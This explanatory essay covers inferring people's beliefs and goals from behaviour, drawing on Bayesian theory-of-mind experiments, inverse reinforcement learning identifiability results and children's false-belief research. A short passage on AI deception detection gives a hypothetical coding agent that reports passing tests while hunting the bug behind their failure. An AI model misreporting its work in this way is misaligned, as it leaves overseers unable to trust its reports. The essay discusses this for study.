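The observer ends up 90% sure that his favourite is Mexican and 82% sure that he expected the Mexican truck. From his walk round the building, the observer can tell only that he expected his favourite to be there, whichever it was. The two combinations in which his favourite is the truck he expected then have a probability of 45% each. His return lets the observer tell them apart, because by then he has seen the Lebanese truck and the observer knows what he believes.

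### How well the model matches people

In the experiment, 16 participants watched short animations of such walks, seen from above. They rated how much the agent liked each truck, and how strongly it had believed at the start that the far spot held the Lebanese truck, the Mexican truck or nothing. Baker and colleagues analysed 73 scenarios, after leaving out five that made no sense for a rational agent. They also tested three simpler models. The table gives the correlation of each model's predictions with the participants' average ratings, where 1 is a perfect match.

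| Model | Desires | Beliefs |
|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.91 | 0.78 |
| Agent always knows which trucks are there | 0.72 | −0.02 |
| Walking costs nothing | 0.75 | 0.10 |
| Cues from the agent's movement only | 0.62 | 0.77 |

A model that cannot represent an agent's false beliefs infers both the agent's desires and its beliefs less accurately, because it cannot properly account for a detour to a truck that isn't there.

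The support for the full model is more uneven than the top row suggests. A simple rule about movement predicted the belief ratings about as well as the full model did, although Baker and colleagues had fitted the rule's weights directly to those ratings and its predictions fell into two crude clusters. The full model predicted the desire ratings well because it distinguished seven broad types of scenario, such as going straight to the near truck or checking the far spot and returning. Within a type, its predictions were essentially unrelated to the ratings.

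A later experiment had more participants, and its model matched their judgements more closely. In *Grounding Language about Belief in a Bayesian Theory-of-Mind*, Ying, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2024) showed 100 people a player collecting keys from closed boxes to reach a gem. The model's judgements correlated with theirs at 0.93 for goals and 0.92 for statements about beliefs, though the latter fell to 0.86 with a different prior. But the player always knew what was in every box, so the observers had to work out what the player knew without ever having to consider that the player might be wrong.

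Both experiments measure agreement with other people, not with the truth. A triangle on a screen has no favourite food, so nobody can check whether the participants were right about it. If people and the model both assume that others act rationally, they can make the same mistake. Baker and colleagues suggest that this may happen outside simple settings, because people plan fairly well when walking to get food, and observers may wrongly expect the same in situations where people plan badly.

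Observers also explain behaviour in different ways when they don't know what the agent knows. In *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015) asked people to explain an agent's route past several places to eat. Some wrote that the agent did not know a doughnut shop was open, some that it wrongly thought a noodle shop was open, and some that it preferred one doughnut shop to another.

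### Two managers who act alike

The first manager from the code-review example, the confident manager, is 95% sure that the code works, and values working code at +10 and broken code at −30. A hypothetical doubtful manager sees the same passing tests but thinks the code has only a 50% chance of working. This manager badly needs the feature and can live with bugs, so values working code at +19 and broken code at −3.

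| | Confident manager | Doubtful manager |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the code works | 95% | 50% |
| Working code, weighted by its chance | 0.95 × 10 = 9.5 | 0.50 × 19 = 9.5 |
| Broken code, weighted by its chance | 0.05 × (−30) = −1.5 | 0.50 × (−3) = −1.5 |
| Value of approving | +8: approves | +8: approves |
| Value of approving at 20% | −22: rejects | +1.4: approves |

Both managers approve, and for both the decision is worth exactly +8. If a trusted audit convinces them that the chance that the code works is only 20%, the confident manager rejects it and the doubtful one still approves. An agent that had guessed the wrong manager would predict this second decision incorrectly, and it could not have detected its mistake from the earlier approval. A manager with any level of confidence *p* between 0 and 100% would also value the original decision at +8 if working code were worth 9.5/*p*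 and broken code were worth −1.5/(1 − *p*).

Different combinations of beliefs and utilities can lead to the same choices because expected value multiplies the two, so a change in one can cancel a change in the other. *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* (2026), which studies decisions by language models, reports the same trade-off in statistical estimates. At realistic sample sizes, choices under uncertainty gave little information about how to divide expected value between beliefs and utilities. The paper does not claim that the division is strictly impossible.

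Watching how each manager responds to news often won't help an agent tell them apart. The audit distinguished the two managers because both adopted its estimate of a 20% chance that the code works. Suppose they instead see a bug report and each updates their own estimate by Bayes' rule. To bring the confident manager from 95% down to 20%, the report must be 76 times as likely if the code is broken as if it works. The same report takes the doubtful manager from 50% to about 1.3%. Approving is then worth −22 to the confident manager and about −2.7 to the doubtful one, so both reject.

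Before the report, each manager's weighted gain from approving is 9.5 and the weighted loss is 1.5, so the gain is about 6.3 times the loss. The report divides that ratio by 76 for both of them, which makes the loss 12 times the gain. Any evidence that they interpret in the same way changes the ratio by the same factor for both, so they always make the same decision. An agent could watch them decide how to act on bug reports for years without learning which manager was which. They would still differ in other ways, since the doubtful manager would not be surprised by a crash and would answer "maybe" if asked whether the code works.

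### Prizes that are worth more when things go well

Decision theorists have a procedure for measuring beliefs through choices, and *Scrutiny and Conservatism* (2026) includes a recent version. The researcher first offers a person choices between guaranteed prizes to learn how much they value each one. The person then chooses between a bet on an uncertain event and a lottery ticket with known odds of winning the same prize. For example, a manager might choose between a team dinner if the code works and a ticket with a chance *t* of winning the dinner. The value of *t* at which the manager switches to the ticket is how likely they think the code is to work. The confident manager should switch at 95% and the doubtful one at 50%.

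The procedure requires the dinner to be worth the same whether or not the code works. That may be false, since a dinner to celebrate a successful release may be more enjoyable than one after a failure. Decision theorists use the term *state-dependent utility* for cases where the value of an outcome depends on the circumstances in which it occurs.

State-dependent utility can make it impossible to tell the two managers apart by their choices. The doubtful manager's values are the confident manager's multiplied by 1.9 when the code works and by 0.1 when it is broken. If this also holds for prizes, a dinner worth 1 to the confident manager is worth 1.9 or 0.1 to the doubtful manager. The bet on working code is then worth 0.95 × 1 = 0.95 to the confident manager and 0.50 × 1.9 = 0.95 to the doubtful manager. The ticket is worth *t* to both, because the doubtful manager's two values for the dinner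 average 1. Both switch at 95%, so the researcher wrongly concludes that the doubtful manager is nearly certain the code works.

### Any goal can explain any behaviour

So far, both managers have chosen sensibly, given what they want and believe. Without that assumption, the ambiguity is much worse.

Computer scientists call this problem *inverse reinforcement learning*. Its methods use a record of someone's behaviour to infer a *reward function*, which scores how good each action is in each situation. Researchers usually use them to teach a machine what to aim for by showing it what people do. Most of these methods assume that the person acts optimally, perhaps with some random errors. Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, asked what happens when a method has to learn both how rational the person is and what the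 person wants.

Armstrong and Mindermann describe a person by a reward function *R* and a *planner* *p*, which turns the reward function into behaviour. The behaviour is a *policy* π, a rule that gives the person's action in every situation, so *p*(*R*) = π. The planner contains all of the person's biases. It also has to account for false beliefs, which they list among the ways people fall short of rationality.

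For any policy and any reward function at all, some planner connects the two. The proof takes one line: choose the planner that produces π whatever the reward is. Suppose an observer knows exactly what a manager would do in every situation. All of the following explanations still fit perfectly:

- The manager wants working code and chooses sensibly.
- The manager wants broken code and always picks the worst way to get it.
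- The manager wants nothing and approves by a fixed routine.
- The manager's only wish, in each situation, is to do whatever they in fact do there.

Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that choosing the simplest explanation doesn't single out the sensible one. They measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it. Any explanation has to contain enough information to reproduce the policy, so none can be much shorter than the policy. The "fixed routine" explanation is just the policy plus an instruction to ignore the reward, so it is about as short as an explanation can be. The "wants broken code" explanation is the sensible one with two minus signs added, so the two are about the same length.

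The explanation that most of us would accept is probably longer than the fixed routine, because it has to specify which of the manager's actions are mistakes and how bad each one is. In one experiment that Armstrong and Mindermann discuss, thinking about an irrelevant number changed what people would pay for goods, and the effect seemed to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of a person would need hundreds of details like this. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that the strange explanations are simple, given a reasonable programming language, but they only conjecture that sensible ones are complicated, and support this with informal arguments.

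The choice between these explanations doesn't matter for predicting what the manager will do, as long as the observer already knows the whole policy. The forum post *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* compares them to two physical theories that always make identical predictions, so we could use either one. But the choice matters once a system acts on the manager's behalf. If the system adopts the "wants broken code" explanation, it will predict every approval correctly and then help to break the code. A system that infers an overseer's values from feedback has the same problem.

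Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that a system that infers people's goals from their behaviour needs *normative assumptions*, which it cannot learn from observation. These are assumptions about what people are likely to want and what counts as reasonable behaviour. People must already share some of them, because they often agree about one another's goals and mistakes.

### Assuming how people choose

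The ambiguity shrinks a lot if we know how the person turns goals into actions. Skalse and Abate worked out exactly what ambiguity remains under the three most common assumptions about this in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024). The first assumption is that people always act optimally. The other two allow noisy choices, and one of them is much like Baker and colleagues' formula.

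When choices are noisy, behaviour reveals the reward function except for two kinds of change. One moves reward between earlier and later moments in a way that cancels out over time. The other moves reward between the possible results of an action without changing their average. For example, suppose a manager is 95% confident that something will work, and values approving it at +10 if it works and −30 if it fails. The average is +8. A manager who likes approving things and doesn't care whether they work could value both results at +8, which gives the same average. An agent that sees only decisions made at 95% confidence can't tell these two managers apart, even if it knows their confidence exactly.

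This ambiguity is harmless if nothing changes. Skalse and Abate prove that the learned reward function will rank every policy correctly in the environment where the method learned it, if the method's assumption about how people choose is right. This guarantee doesn't hold if the odds change. At 20%, the first set of values gives −22 and the second still gives +8. Skalse and Abate show that even after a slight change in the odds, some pairs of reward functions that fit the old behaviour equally well disagree as much as the paper's measure allows. This is a worst case, and a typical error could be much smaller.

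The usual set-up also assumes that the person knows how likely each action is to lead to each result. Rawat and Rust (2026) drop this assumption in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a survey that compares inverse reinforcement learning with similar methods in economics. They treat the person's rewards, beliefs about what each action leads to, and rate of discounting the future as unknown. By their count, a problem with 10 situations and 2 actions has 211 unknown numbers, while a complete record of behaviour supplies only 10.

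Researchers therefore have to assume some of the unknowns to recover the others. They can recover a person's rewards if they know the person's beliefs, how much the person discounts future rewards, and the reward for one action in each situation, such as 0 for rejecting a code change. If the reward for that action is wrong, the model will still fit past behaviour perfectly but may predict wrongly when conditions change.

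Economists often fill in beliefs by assuming *rational expectations*, which means that people's beliefs match the true odds. This rules out the cases where separating beliefs from facts is useful. In the example of the missing test, the true chance that the code works is 20%, but the confident manager doesn't know this and approves. An economist who assumed rational expectations would take the manager to know the true chance. If the economist also knew that working code is worth +10 to the manager, they would conclude from the approval that the manager's loss from broken code is less than 2.5, when it is actually 30.

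When goals are known, behaviour can also reveal beliefs. Rawat and Rust describe a study of professional tennis players by Anderson and colleagues. The researchers could safely assume that a server wants to win the game, which is a clearer goal than most office decisions have. With some restrictions on the form beliefs could take, they recovered what servers believed about how the direction of a serve affects their chance of winning.

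An agent may not need to recover all of a principal's goals and beliefs to predict what the principal will do. Rawat and Rust note that, for some new conditions, every explanation that fits past behaviour gives the same prediction. Here, the explanations agree on how the two managers would respond to a bug report but not on how they would respond to the audit.

### More environments

A longer record of the same kind will not resolve the remaining ambiguity. *Provenance and Authorization in Autobiographical Language Models* (2026) proves a simple version of this. If two possible worlds would produce the same record but call for different actions, any method that uses only the record will be wrong at least half the time in one of them, however long the record is. To tell the worlds apart, the method also needs a reliable statement from the person, an experiment, or a good reason to rule one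 world out.

Watching the person under different conditions is one way to get different information. According to Rawat and Rust, Cao and colleagues proved in 2021 that two environments can be enough to recover a person's rewards, up to a constant, if actions lead to sufficiently different results in each. The two managers would act differently when reviewing a change that both knew had a 20% chance of working. The proof assumes that the person knows the odds and wants the same things in both environments, so it recovers goals by taking beliefs as given.

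*Identification of Rational Inattention-Additive Random Utility Models* (2026) shows that choices can in principle reveal even mistaken beliefs. It assumes that people decide how much attention to give by weighing its benefit against its cost. The researcher also needs to observe variables that separately shift the value of each option and the cost of attention. Even then, it is difficult to work out beliefs that the researcher doesn't know in advance, because the method needs one option's value in full but can recover only some features of it.

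Even if behaviour cannot fully reveal someone's goals and beliefs, it may still set bounds on predictions of what they will do next. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, derived such bounds for agents that act on an internal model of the world, in environments where nobody has observed them. But observing an agent in more environments does not solve Armstrong and Mindermann's problem, because a sufficiently strange planner can explain behaviour in all of them.

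### What the person could see and what they say

An agent can often infer a person's belief from what they could see, without observing their behaviour. The food-truck model does this with the student's line of sight. *AutoToM* (2025) describes a system that does it for characters in written stories. When something changes in a story, the system uses a language model to judge whether the character noticed. Unless the story clearly indicates that they did, the system leaves the character's belief unchanged.

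Knowing what the manager saw is probably the most useful addition in the case of the missing test. If the agent's logs show that the manager never opened the file, the manager's approval is no longer evidence of not caring about bugs. But a colleague might have mentioned the missing test at lunch, and then the agent would be wrong to assume the manager didn't know about it. Even if the agent knows what someone saw, it may not know what they concluded. The confident and doubtful managers saw the same passing tests, but one was 95% confident and the other 50%.

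The agent could ask its principal. A manager who replies "it's a coin toss, but we need it by Friday" has revealed both a belief and a goal. *Behavioral Inference at Scale* (2025) recommends asking for explanations, based on an experiment in which agents moved around a simulated environment. A predictor inferred the agents' motivations from their movements almost perfectly, but identified their belief systems less than half the time. The belief systems were general outlooks rather than beliefs about particular facts, so the result may not carry over to a manager's opinion of some code.

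People don't always report their beliefs accurately, and an overseer may have reasons not to. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026) describes a way to check stated beliefs against decisions and applies it to language models. Suppose a manager claims to be 95% sure that each of a hundred changes works, but approves most of those that do work and rejects most of those that don't. No fixed set of goals could explain all of these decisions if the manager believed 95% each time, so the manager must be using information that the stated 95% leaves out. The test can show that a stated belief is false but can't show that it is true, since a manager who approves everything would pass no matter what belief they stated.

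### Assuming that people are roughly rational

Almost every method above assumes that people choose fairly well given their own goals and beliefs. This assumption rules out the interpretation that the manager wants broken code and fails to get it. It is probably the least controversial of the normative assumptions that Armstrong and Mindermann say are needed. How much error it allows depends on its exact form.

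Skalse and Abate find that a method for inferring goals from behaviour that assumes perfect optimality works only if the behaviour really is optimal. A method that assumes noisy choices can still learn which actions are best for a person when its assumed pattern of errors is wrong, as long as the person takes the best action more often than any other in every situation. To rank all policies correctly, and not just find the best ones, the method needs correct assumptions about everything except the amount of noise.

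False beliefs cause problems even for methods that assume people are only roughly rational. A manager who has not heard about missing tests will approve bad code every time, so the wrong action is the most common one. Random noise in the model can't account for this pattern, and the method will infer that the manager prefers to approve bad code. Assuming rough rationality therefore works best when combined with information about what the person could see. The agent can then judge the manager's choices against what the manager probably believed.

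### Attributing beliefs and goals to language models

The same problem arises when people try to explain what an AI system is doing. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, 2025) point out that knowing any two of an agent's beliefs, desires and actions often lets us predict the third. We can usually guess an animal's desires, because feeding, fleeing, fighting and mating cover most situations, so we can infer its beliefs from its actions. With a language model, we often have only its behaviour and are unsure of both its goals and its beliefs.

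Human managers are closer to the animals in this respect, because we know a good deal about what people in offices tend to want, though not how much each of them minds a bug. A language model's apparent beliefs are also less stable than a person's. Changing the prompt may change what the model believes, or may only lead it to play a character who believes something else, and it is hard to tell which.

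Smith and colleagues doubt that even people always have precise beliefs. Someone who arrives at work without a keycard may say that they left it at home. We could describe them as believing that it is on the bed, in a coat pocket or on some flat surface. Several of these descriptions would predict the same behaviour, and there may be no further fact about which one is correct.

In an ordinary conversation, a language model's only actions are its words, so observers have no other behaviour to check them against. Smith and colleagues suggest that models working as agents may be easier to interpret. If a coding agent reports that its tests pass but then starts looking for the bug that made them fail, observers have some evidence that it believes the tests failed.

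## What children understand first about other minds

Young children also learn to predict people from what they want and believe, and they seem to learn about wanting first. Many 18-month-olds will hand an adult a food that they dislike themselves if she has shown that she likes it. Most children can't reliably predict how someone with a false belief will act until they are about four. This gap of more than two years may mean that the mind handles goals and beliefs separately, but it could also reflect differences in what the tests at each age require.

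### Broccoli and crackers

The best-known evidence on how young children understand desires comes from *Early Reasoning About Desires* (1997). Repacholi and Gopnik let 81 children aged about 14 months and 78 aged about 18 months taste goldfish crackers and raw broccoli, and nearly all preferred the crackers. The experimenter then tasted both foods. With half the children she acted delighted by the crackers and disgusted by the broccoli, and with the other half she did the reverse. Afterwards she held out her hand midway between the bowls and asked, "Can you give me some?" She looked at neither bowl, so the children had to work out what she wanted from her earlier reactions.

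| | 14 months | 18 months |
|---|---|---|
| Gave her nothing | 68% | 30% |
| Gave the right food when she liked crackers | 72% | 76% |
| Gave the right food when she liked broccoli | 13% (1 of 8) | 69% (18 of 26) |

The last two rows count only the children who gave her something. The younger ones mostly gave her crackers, whatever she had liked.

The contrast between 13% and 69% depends on only eight of the younger children, because 81% of the 14-month-olds who saw the experimenter enjoy the broccoli gave her nothing. Repacholi and Gopnik suspect that some of these children noticed that she wanted something they disliked and didn't know how to respond. The change also seems to come at about 18 months. When Repacholi and Gopnik split the older group by age, the younger half gave the wrong food 50% of the time when she liked broccoli, no better than guessing, while the older half did so only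 8% of the time.

Repacholi and Gopnik argue that the older children were not simply trying to see her smile again. If they were, the younger children would have tried to do the same, and the children seemed more entertained by her disgust, which made them laugh. They propose that children learn that preferences differ when they see other people want things the children don't want. *The Child as Econometrician* (2014) develops this idea into a statistical model of how children infer preferences from choices.

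Both bowls were in full view, so the child and the experimenter agreed on every relevant fact, and the child did not need to think about beliefs.

### Using the facts in place of beliefs

Wellman and Woolley (1990) argue in *From simple desires to ordinary beliefs* that most two-year-olds have only a "simple desire psychology". A child who knows that Jill wants her ball, and that the ball is in the kitchen, can predict that Jill will look there. The child uses her own knowledge of where the ball is and attributes no belief to Jill. An AI agent also substitutes its own knowledge for someone else's if it uses its own 20% estimate to predict the actions of the manager who never heard about the missing test.

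Wellman and Woolley first showed that 16 children, with an average age of two years and ten months, could reason about desires. In one story, Sam wants his rabbit, which may be in one of two places. He looks in the first and, depending on the version, finds the rabbit, a dog or nothing. The children had to say whether he would keep looking, and 13 of the 16 were right on at least five of six such stories. In another story, Johnny wants a dog and finds one, so he should stop looking, while Sam should keep looking after finding a dog. The children predicted both correctly in 69% of these pairs of stories.

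A second experiment tested how well 20 children around their third birthday could predict behaviour from desires and from beliefs. In the desire stories, the child chose between two activities, such as puzzles in the classroom and sand in the playground, and then heard that Betsy wanted the other one. In the belief stories, the child guessed which of two places Sam's puppy was in and then heard that Sam thought it was in the other. The children correctly predicted where the character would go in 93% of the desire stories and 73% of the belief stories. Seventeen of the 20 got all three desire stories right, but only nine did so for the belief stories.

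This comparison is fairer than comparing the broccoli task with the false-belief task, because its two kinds of story are so alike. But 73% is well above chance, so many of these children could use a belief that differed from their own guess. They did not have to set aside a known fact, because nobody had told them where the puppy was.

Wellman and Woolley made the task harder by showing children the same objects in two places, such as markers in a desk and in a toy box, and telling them that Bill thought there were markers only in the desk. A child who predicts from desires and facts alone should be equally likely to say that Bill will look in either place. The children's answers did not differ reliably from an even split, which fits this account, but Wellman and Woolley acknowledge that the children may have been guessing.

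*Meta-Analysis of Theory-of-Mind Development* (Wellman, Cross and Watson, 2001) combined 178 studies of children's understanding of false beliefs. At two and a half, children answered wrongly more than 80% of the time. Guessing would have made them right about half the time, so they clearly weren't guessing. They reached 50% correct at about three years and eight months, and were reliably better than chance from the age of four. The odds of a correct answer roughly tripled with each year of age.

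Children's accuracy did not differ significantly between questions about where the character would look, what he thought and what he would say. We would expect this if children use one representation of the belief to answer all three, although similar averages can't establish that they do. The difficulty is not specific to other people's minds, since children were just as bad at reporting their own earlier false beliefs. After finding candies in a crayon box, for example, young children often failed to say that they had expected crayons.

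In 2004, Wellman and David Liu arranged several of these abilities into a scale. In studies of hundreds of preschoolers in North America and Europe, children usually mastered five tasks in this order:

1. Two people can want different things.
2. Two people can believe different things when the child doesn't know who is right.
3. Someone who has not seen inside a container doesn't know what it holds.
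4. Someone can believe something that the child knows to be false.
5. Someone can feel one emotion and show another.

The scale supports the order found in Wellman and Woolley's experiments. It also shows that "understanding beliefs" covers several abilities, and that the first desire task and the first belief task are much closer together than the broccoli task and the task about Maxi's chocolate.

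### Avoiding the sick kitten

In the standard false-belief task, the character wants to find something. Cassidy (1998) and Leslie and Polizzi (1998) asked what would happen if the character wanted to avoid it instead. *Belief-desire reasoning as a process of selection* (Leslie, German and Polizzi, 2005) reuses a story in which a girl has a piece of fish to put in one of two boxes. One box contains a sick kitten that would get worse if it ate the fish, so she wants to use the other box. While she is away, the kitten moves to the other box. The correct prediction is that she will avoid the first box, where she thinks the kitten is, and put the fish in the second, where the kitten really is.

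Leslie and colleagues tested 34 children aged four to five and a half who had all passed a standard false-belief task. Half heard the story above, and half heard a version in which the girl sees the kitten move. The table gives the correct prediction for each combination of goal and belief.

| | Character knows where it is | Character is wrong about where it is |
|---|---|---|
| Wants to find it | Box that holds it (too easy to test) | Empty box (all these children had passed) |
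| Wants to avoid it | Empty box (94% correct) | Box that holds it (12% correct) |

Other experiments with avoidance stories found higher pass rates, of 25% and 50%, and both of the original 1998 studies found about 38%. Cassidy reported in 1995 that 20% of adults also failed the task.

The children had the information they needed to predict what the girl would do. Before making the prediction, all of them could say where she thought the kitten was, although a few needed to hear the story twice. In a later experiment, Leslie and colleagues also reminded the children, just before the last question, what the girl wanted, but only 25% passed.

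These children therefore do badly on the second test of separability, which is whether changing one input has the right effect on the prediction. If the character is wrong about where the object is, changing her goal from finding it to avoiding it should move the prediction from the empty box to the full one. If she wants to avoid the object, changing her belief about its location from true to false should also move the prediction to the full box. Most children still choose the empty box in both cases.

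Children who wrongly choose the empty box could be leaving out either input. If they ignore the girl's belief, they will expect her to avoid the kitten's real location. If they ignore her wish to avoid the kitten, they will expect her to go to the empty box because she thinks the kitten is there.

Leslie and colleagues propose that children assume by default that other people's beliefs are true, a sensible assumption because everyday beliefs usually are. To attribute a false belief, a child has to suppress the object's real location and switch attention to the other one. Predicting avoidance also requires switching attention, from the thing the character wants to avoid to the alternative. Four-year-olds can make either switch alone but find it much harder to make both at once.

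The switches might combine in two ways. In the serial model, the child works out the belief first and then applies the goal to it. In the kitten story, the child must then return to a box they have just suppressed, which is difficult. In the parallel model, the child tracks only one location, and the goal and the belief can each signal a switch. When both do, the signals have to cancel out. The serial model is closer to the expected-value formula, in which the goal is applied to the outcomes the person expects.

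The evidence so far favours the parallel model. When Leslie and colleagues asked for "the first place" the girl would try to put the fish, the pass rate rose from 25% to 71%, and children who heard the version with a true belief still did well. Leslie and colleagues point out that only the parallel model predicted this improvement. This is probably because, in the parallel model, the child has to work out the false belief again when predicting the action, so wording that draws attention to that belief can help. In the serial model, the child has already worked it out to say where the girl thinks the kitten is.

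If the parallel model is right, four-year-olds use a shortcut to combine goals and beliefs. They first find what the character wants or wants to avoid in the real world, not in the world as the character sees it, and then adjust the answer. The shortcut works when only one adjustment is needed but often fails when two are.

The word "not" doesn't seem to cause the difficulty. When a story described a desire negatively but let children identify early on what the character wanted and keep track of it, they did about as well as on a standard task. Children also failed when the character had no wish to avoid anything, as in a story about a "mixed-up man" who always does the opposite of what he wants. About 82% of children could predict where he would look if his belief was true, but only 12% could if it was false.

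These results are hard to reconcile with Wimmer and Perner's study, in which children successfully predicted what a mistaken character would tell a rival, although this also takes two switches. Perhaps a child can hardly think about a lie without starting from what the liar believes, which encourages the serial method, whereas in the kitten task a child can easily start from the kitten. No experiment described here tests this explanation directly.

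A similar pattern may appear when older children reason about what one person thinks another person thinks. *Desires and beliefs* (2025) tested each combination of a true or false belief with a wish to approach or avoid something, and false beliefs combined with avoidance were again the hardest. But most children did poorly in three of the four combinations, which makes it hard to show that false belief and avoidance together add more difficulty than the sum of their separate effects.

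### Looking and helping before the age of three

In all of these tasks, children had to answer a question or respond to a request. Some researchers argue that this hides what younger children understand, and that infants already take false beliefs into account.

The first evidence came from how long infants look at events, on the assumption that they look longer at surprising ones. *Interest contagion in violation-of-expectation-based false-belief tasks* describes Onishi and Baillargeon's 2005 experiment, in which 15-month-olds watched an actor hide a toy that then moved in her absence. The infants looked longer when she searched in the new location than when she searched where she had left it, so they seemed to expect her to act on her false belief. But on some accounts, infants could predict her search using something simpler than a representation of belief.

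Southgate, Senju and Csibra reported in 2007 that 25-month-olds looked in advance to where a mistaken person would reach. In 2009, Buttelmann and colleagues reported that 18-month-olds took a man's beliefs into account when they helped him. If he struggled to open a box he wrongly thought contained his toy, they tended to fetch the toy from the box where it really was. If he knew the toy had moved, they tended to help him open the box he was struggling with.

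Other laboratories have had trouble repeating these findings. Schuwerk, Priewasser and colleagues (2018), in *The robustness and generalizability of findings on spontaneous false belief sensitivity*, failed to reproduce the anticipatory looking in 48 two- and three-year-olds, and failed again in a preregistered experiment with 78 children aged 25 months. In *Eighteen-month-olds’ memory interference and distraction in a modified A-not-B task*, only 7 of 22 children looked first at the place the false belief predicted, which did not differ from chance.

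*A two-lab direct replication attempt of Southgate, Senju and Csibra (2007)*, by Kampis, Kármán and colleagues (2021), is the most informative attempt because two of the original experimenters took part. The researchers followed the original videos and procedure as closely as they could and tested 160 two-year-olds in two laboratories. Only about half of the children looked to the right place even when they could predict the action without considering the person's beliefs. If children don't anticipate an action in this easier case, where they look can't show whether they would take a false belief into account. The result therefore removes a piece of evidence that two-year-olds understand false beliefs, but it doesn't show that they lack this understanding.

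Helping has not proved a more reliable measure. Crivello and Poulin-Dubois reported in 2018 that they could not reproduce Buttelmann and colleagues' result. *Actions do not speak louder than words* (2020) covers a related task, in which someone swaps two hidden objects without an adult seeing. The adult then points to a box and asks for the "sefo", a made-up word. To hand her the right object, the child has to realise which one she thinks is in that box. Two-year-olds showed no sign of considering her belief, either in the original task or in a version with a more natural request.

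Results are much more consistent for slightly older children. According to *Mistaken Max befriends Duplo girl*, seven out of seven studies found correct anticipatory looking just before the age of three. Many of these children look towards where the mistaken person will go, even while they give the wrong answer out loud. They may have an implicit understanding that they cannot yet use in an answer, or they may already understand beliefs but find the question confusing. Sensitivity to false beliefs seems to start about a year before children pass the standard test, and the evidence that it starts any earlier is weak. The broccoli result should also be treated with caution, because only 34 children gave the experimenter any food in the condition that matters most.

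### A missing concept or a demanding task

*Pragmatic Development and the False Belief Task* (Westra, 2016) describes two explanations of why children start to pass the false belief task at about four years old. The first is that younger children don't yet have the concept of a belief, a picture of the world that can be wrong. The second is that they have the concept but lack the attention and self-control to use it in a demanding task.

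Some experiments that make the task easier support the second explanation. *Are the classic false belief tasks cursed?* (2021) describes one by Setoh, Scott and Baillargeon in which two-and-a-half-year-olds correctly predicted that Emma would look for her apple in a bowl, as long as they didn't know where the apple had gone. When the experimenters told them where it was, they pointed there instead. The children may have been unable to hold back the obvious response, or may have assumed that Emma knew what they knew. Other versions that hid the object's location gave mixed results, and one was hard even for four-year-olds.

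The demands of a task can matter even when nobody asks the child a direct question. *Processing Demands Impact 3-Year-Olds’ Performance in a Spontaneous-Response Task* uses this to defend the claim that young children understand false beliefs but show it only when the task leaves them enough capacity. Passing false-belief tasks is also linked to *executive function*, which covers abilities such as self-control and switching attention. In *Relations between false belief understanding and executive function in early childhood*, Devine and Hughes found that the link was moderate across 102 studies of 9,994 children aged three to six. But this link fits both explanations, because self-control might help children acquire the concept of belief as well as use it.

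Wellman and colleagues argue that young children fail false-belief tasks because they lack the concept of false belief. In their meta-analysis, several changes made the task easier, such as presenting the object's move as a deliberate trick or having the object disappear instead of moving. These changes helped older and younger children about equally. If young children already understood false beliefs, the right changes should have helped them most and brought them above chance. However, the analysis only covered studies up to 1998, so it did not include more recent simplified tasks.

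Leslie and colleagues' results suggest that lacking the concept of belief doesn't fully explain children's failures. The four-year-olds who failed the kitten task had correctly attributed a false belief moments earlier, so they must have failed for some other reason. The word "first" helped them, and it also helps three-year-olds with the standard task. This suggests that three-year-olds may fail partly because overriding what they know takes effort, although it doesn't show that they fully understand beliefs.

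### Wanting something or having a reason to do it

Critics have also questioned whether young children who succeed on tasks about desires actually understand desires. *Teleological origins of mentalistic action explanations* (1998) illustrates the alternative with two answers to why the chicken crossed the road: "to get to the other side" and "it wanted to be on the other side". The first answer explains the action by its result, and only the second mentions a mental state. On this view, one-year-olds explain actions by their results and learn to attribute mental states later.

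Much of the infant evidence can be explained without assuming that infants understand desires. *Three-Year-Olds' Understanding of Desire Reports Is Robust to Conflict* (2018) describes an experiment by Woodward in which infants repeatedly saw a hand reach for one of two toys. After the toys switched places, the infants looked longer when the hand reached for the other toy than when it reached for the same toy in its new position. Nine-month-olds showed this pattern, and five-month-olds showed it less clearly. The infants had connected the action to a particular object, but they could have done so without thinking that the person wanted it. Hobbs and Spelke (2015) conclude that the evidence on when children come to understand preferences and desires conflicts.

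Incompatible desires are a better test than the broccoli task of whether a child thinks people simply do what is good. A child who thinks this should be confused when two players want a ball to land in different places, because both can't be the good result. The broccoli task creates no such conflict, since the experimenter can have the broccoli while the child eats the crackers. *Linguistic Practice and False-belief Tasks* takes it as a fact that young children struggle to attribute incompatible desires, and tries to explain both this and why they understand desires before beliefs.

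Hannes Rakoczy, a developmental psychologist, has argued that a unified ability to attribute attitudes such as belief and desire appears at about four, and that younger children track something simpler. Children would then come to understand desires and beliefs properly at around the same age, which would remove much of the gap between the two. Yet in a 2007 experiment by Rakoczy, Felix Warneken and Michael Tomasello, three-year-olds understood that two people can have incompatible desires. *Three-Year-Olds' Understanding of Desire Reports Is Robust to Conflict* also concludes that three-year-olds can handle conflicting desires. Children therefore probably still understand desires before false beliefs, but the gap may be closer to one year than to two and a half.

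### Knowledge before belief

Jonathan Phillips and colleagues argue in *Knowledge before Belief* (2021) that we can recognise what someone knows without first working out what that person believes. A child would then not have to understand belief before understanding knowledge, as would seem necessary if knowledge is a kind of belief. The researchers cite evidence that monkeys and apes distinguish individuals who know something from those who don't, though it is much less clear that these animals attribute false beliefs. They also cite evidence that adults judge what someone knows faster than what someone believes.

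If a child knows only that Sally doesn't know where her marble is, the child has no reason to expect her to look in one place rather than another. Knowing that Sally falsely believes it is in the basket lets the child predict that she will look there. Tracking knowledge is still enough for many everyday purposes, because it separates people who can act on a fact from those who can't.

Results from the Wellman and Liu scale seem to contradict this argument, since children in North America and Europe usually understand differing beliefs before they understand ignorance. But children in China and Iran usually pass the ignorance task first. One proposed reason is that parents there talk more about what people know, while Western parents talk more about people having different opinions.

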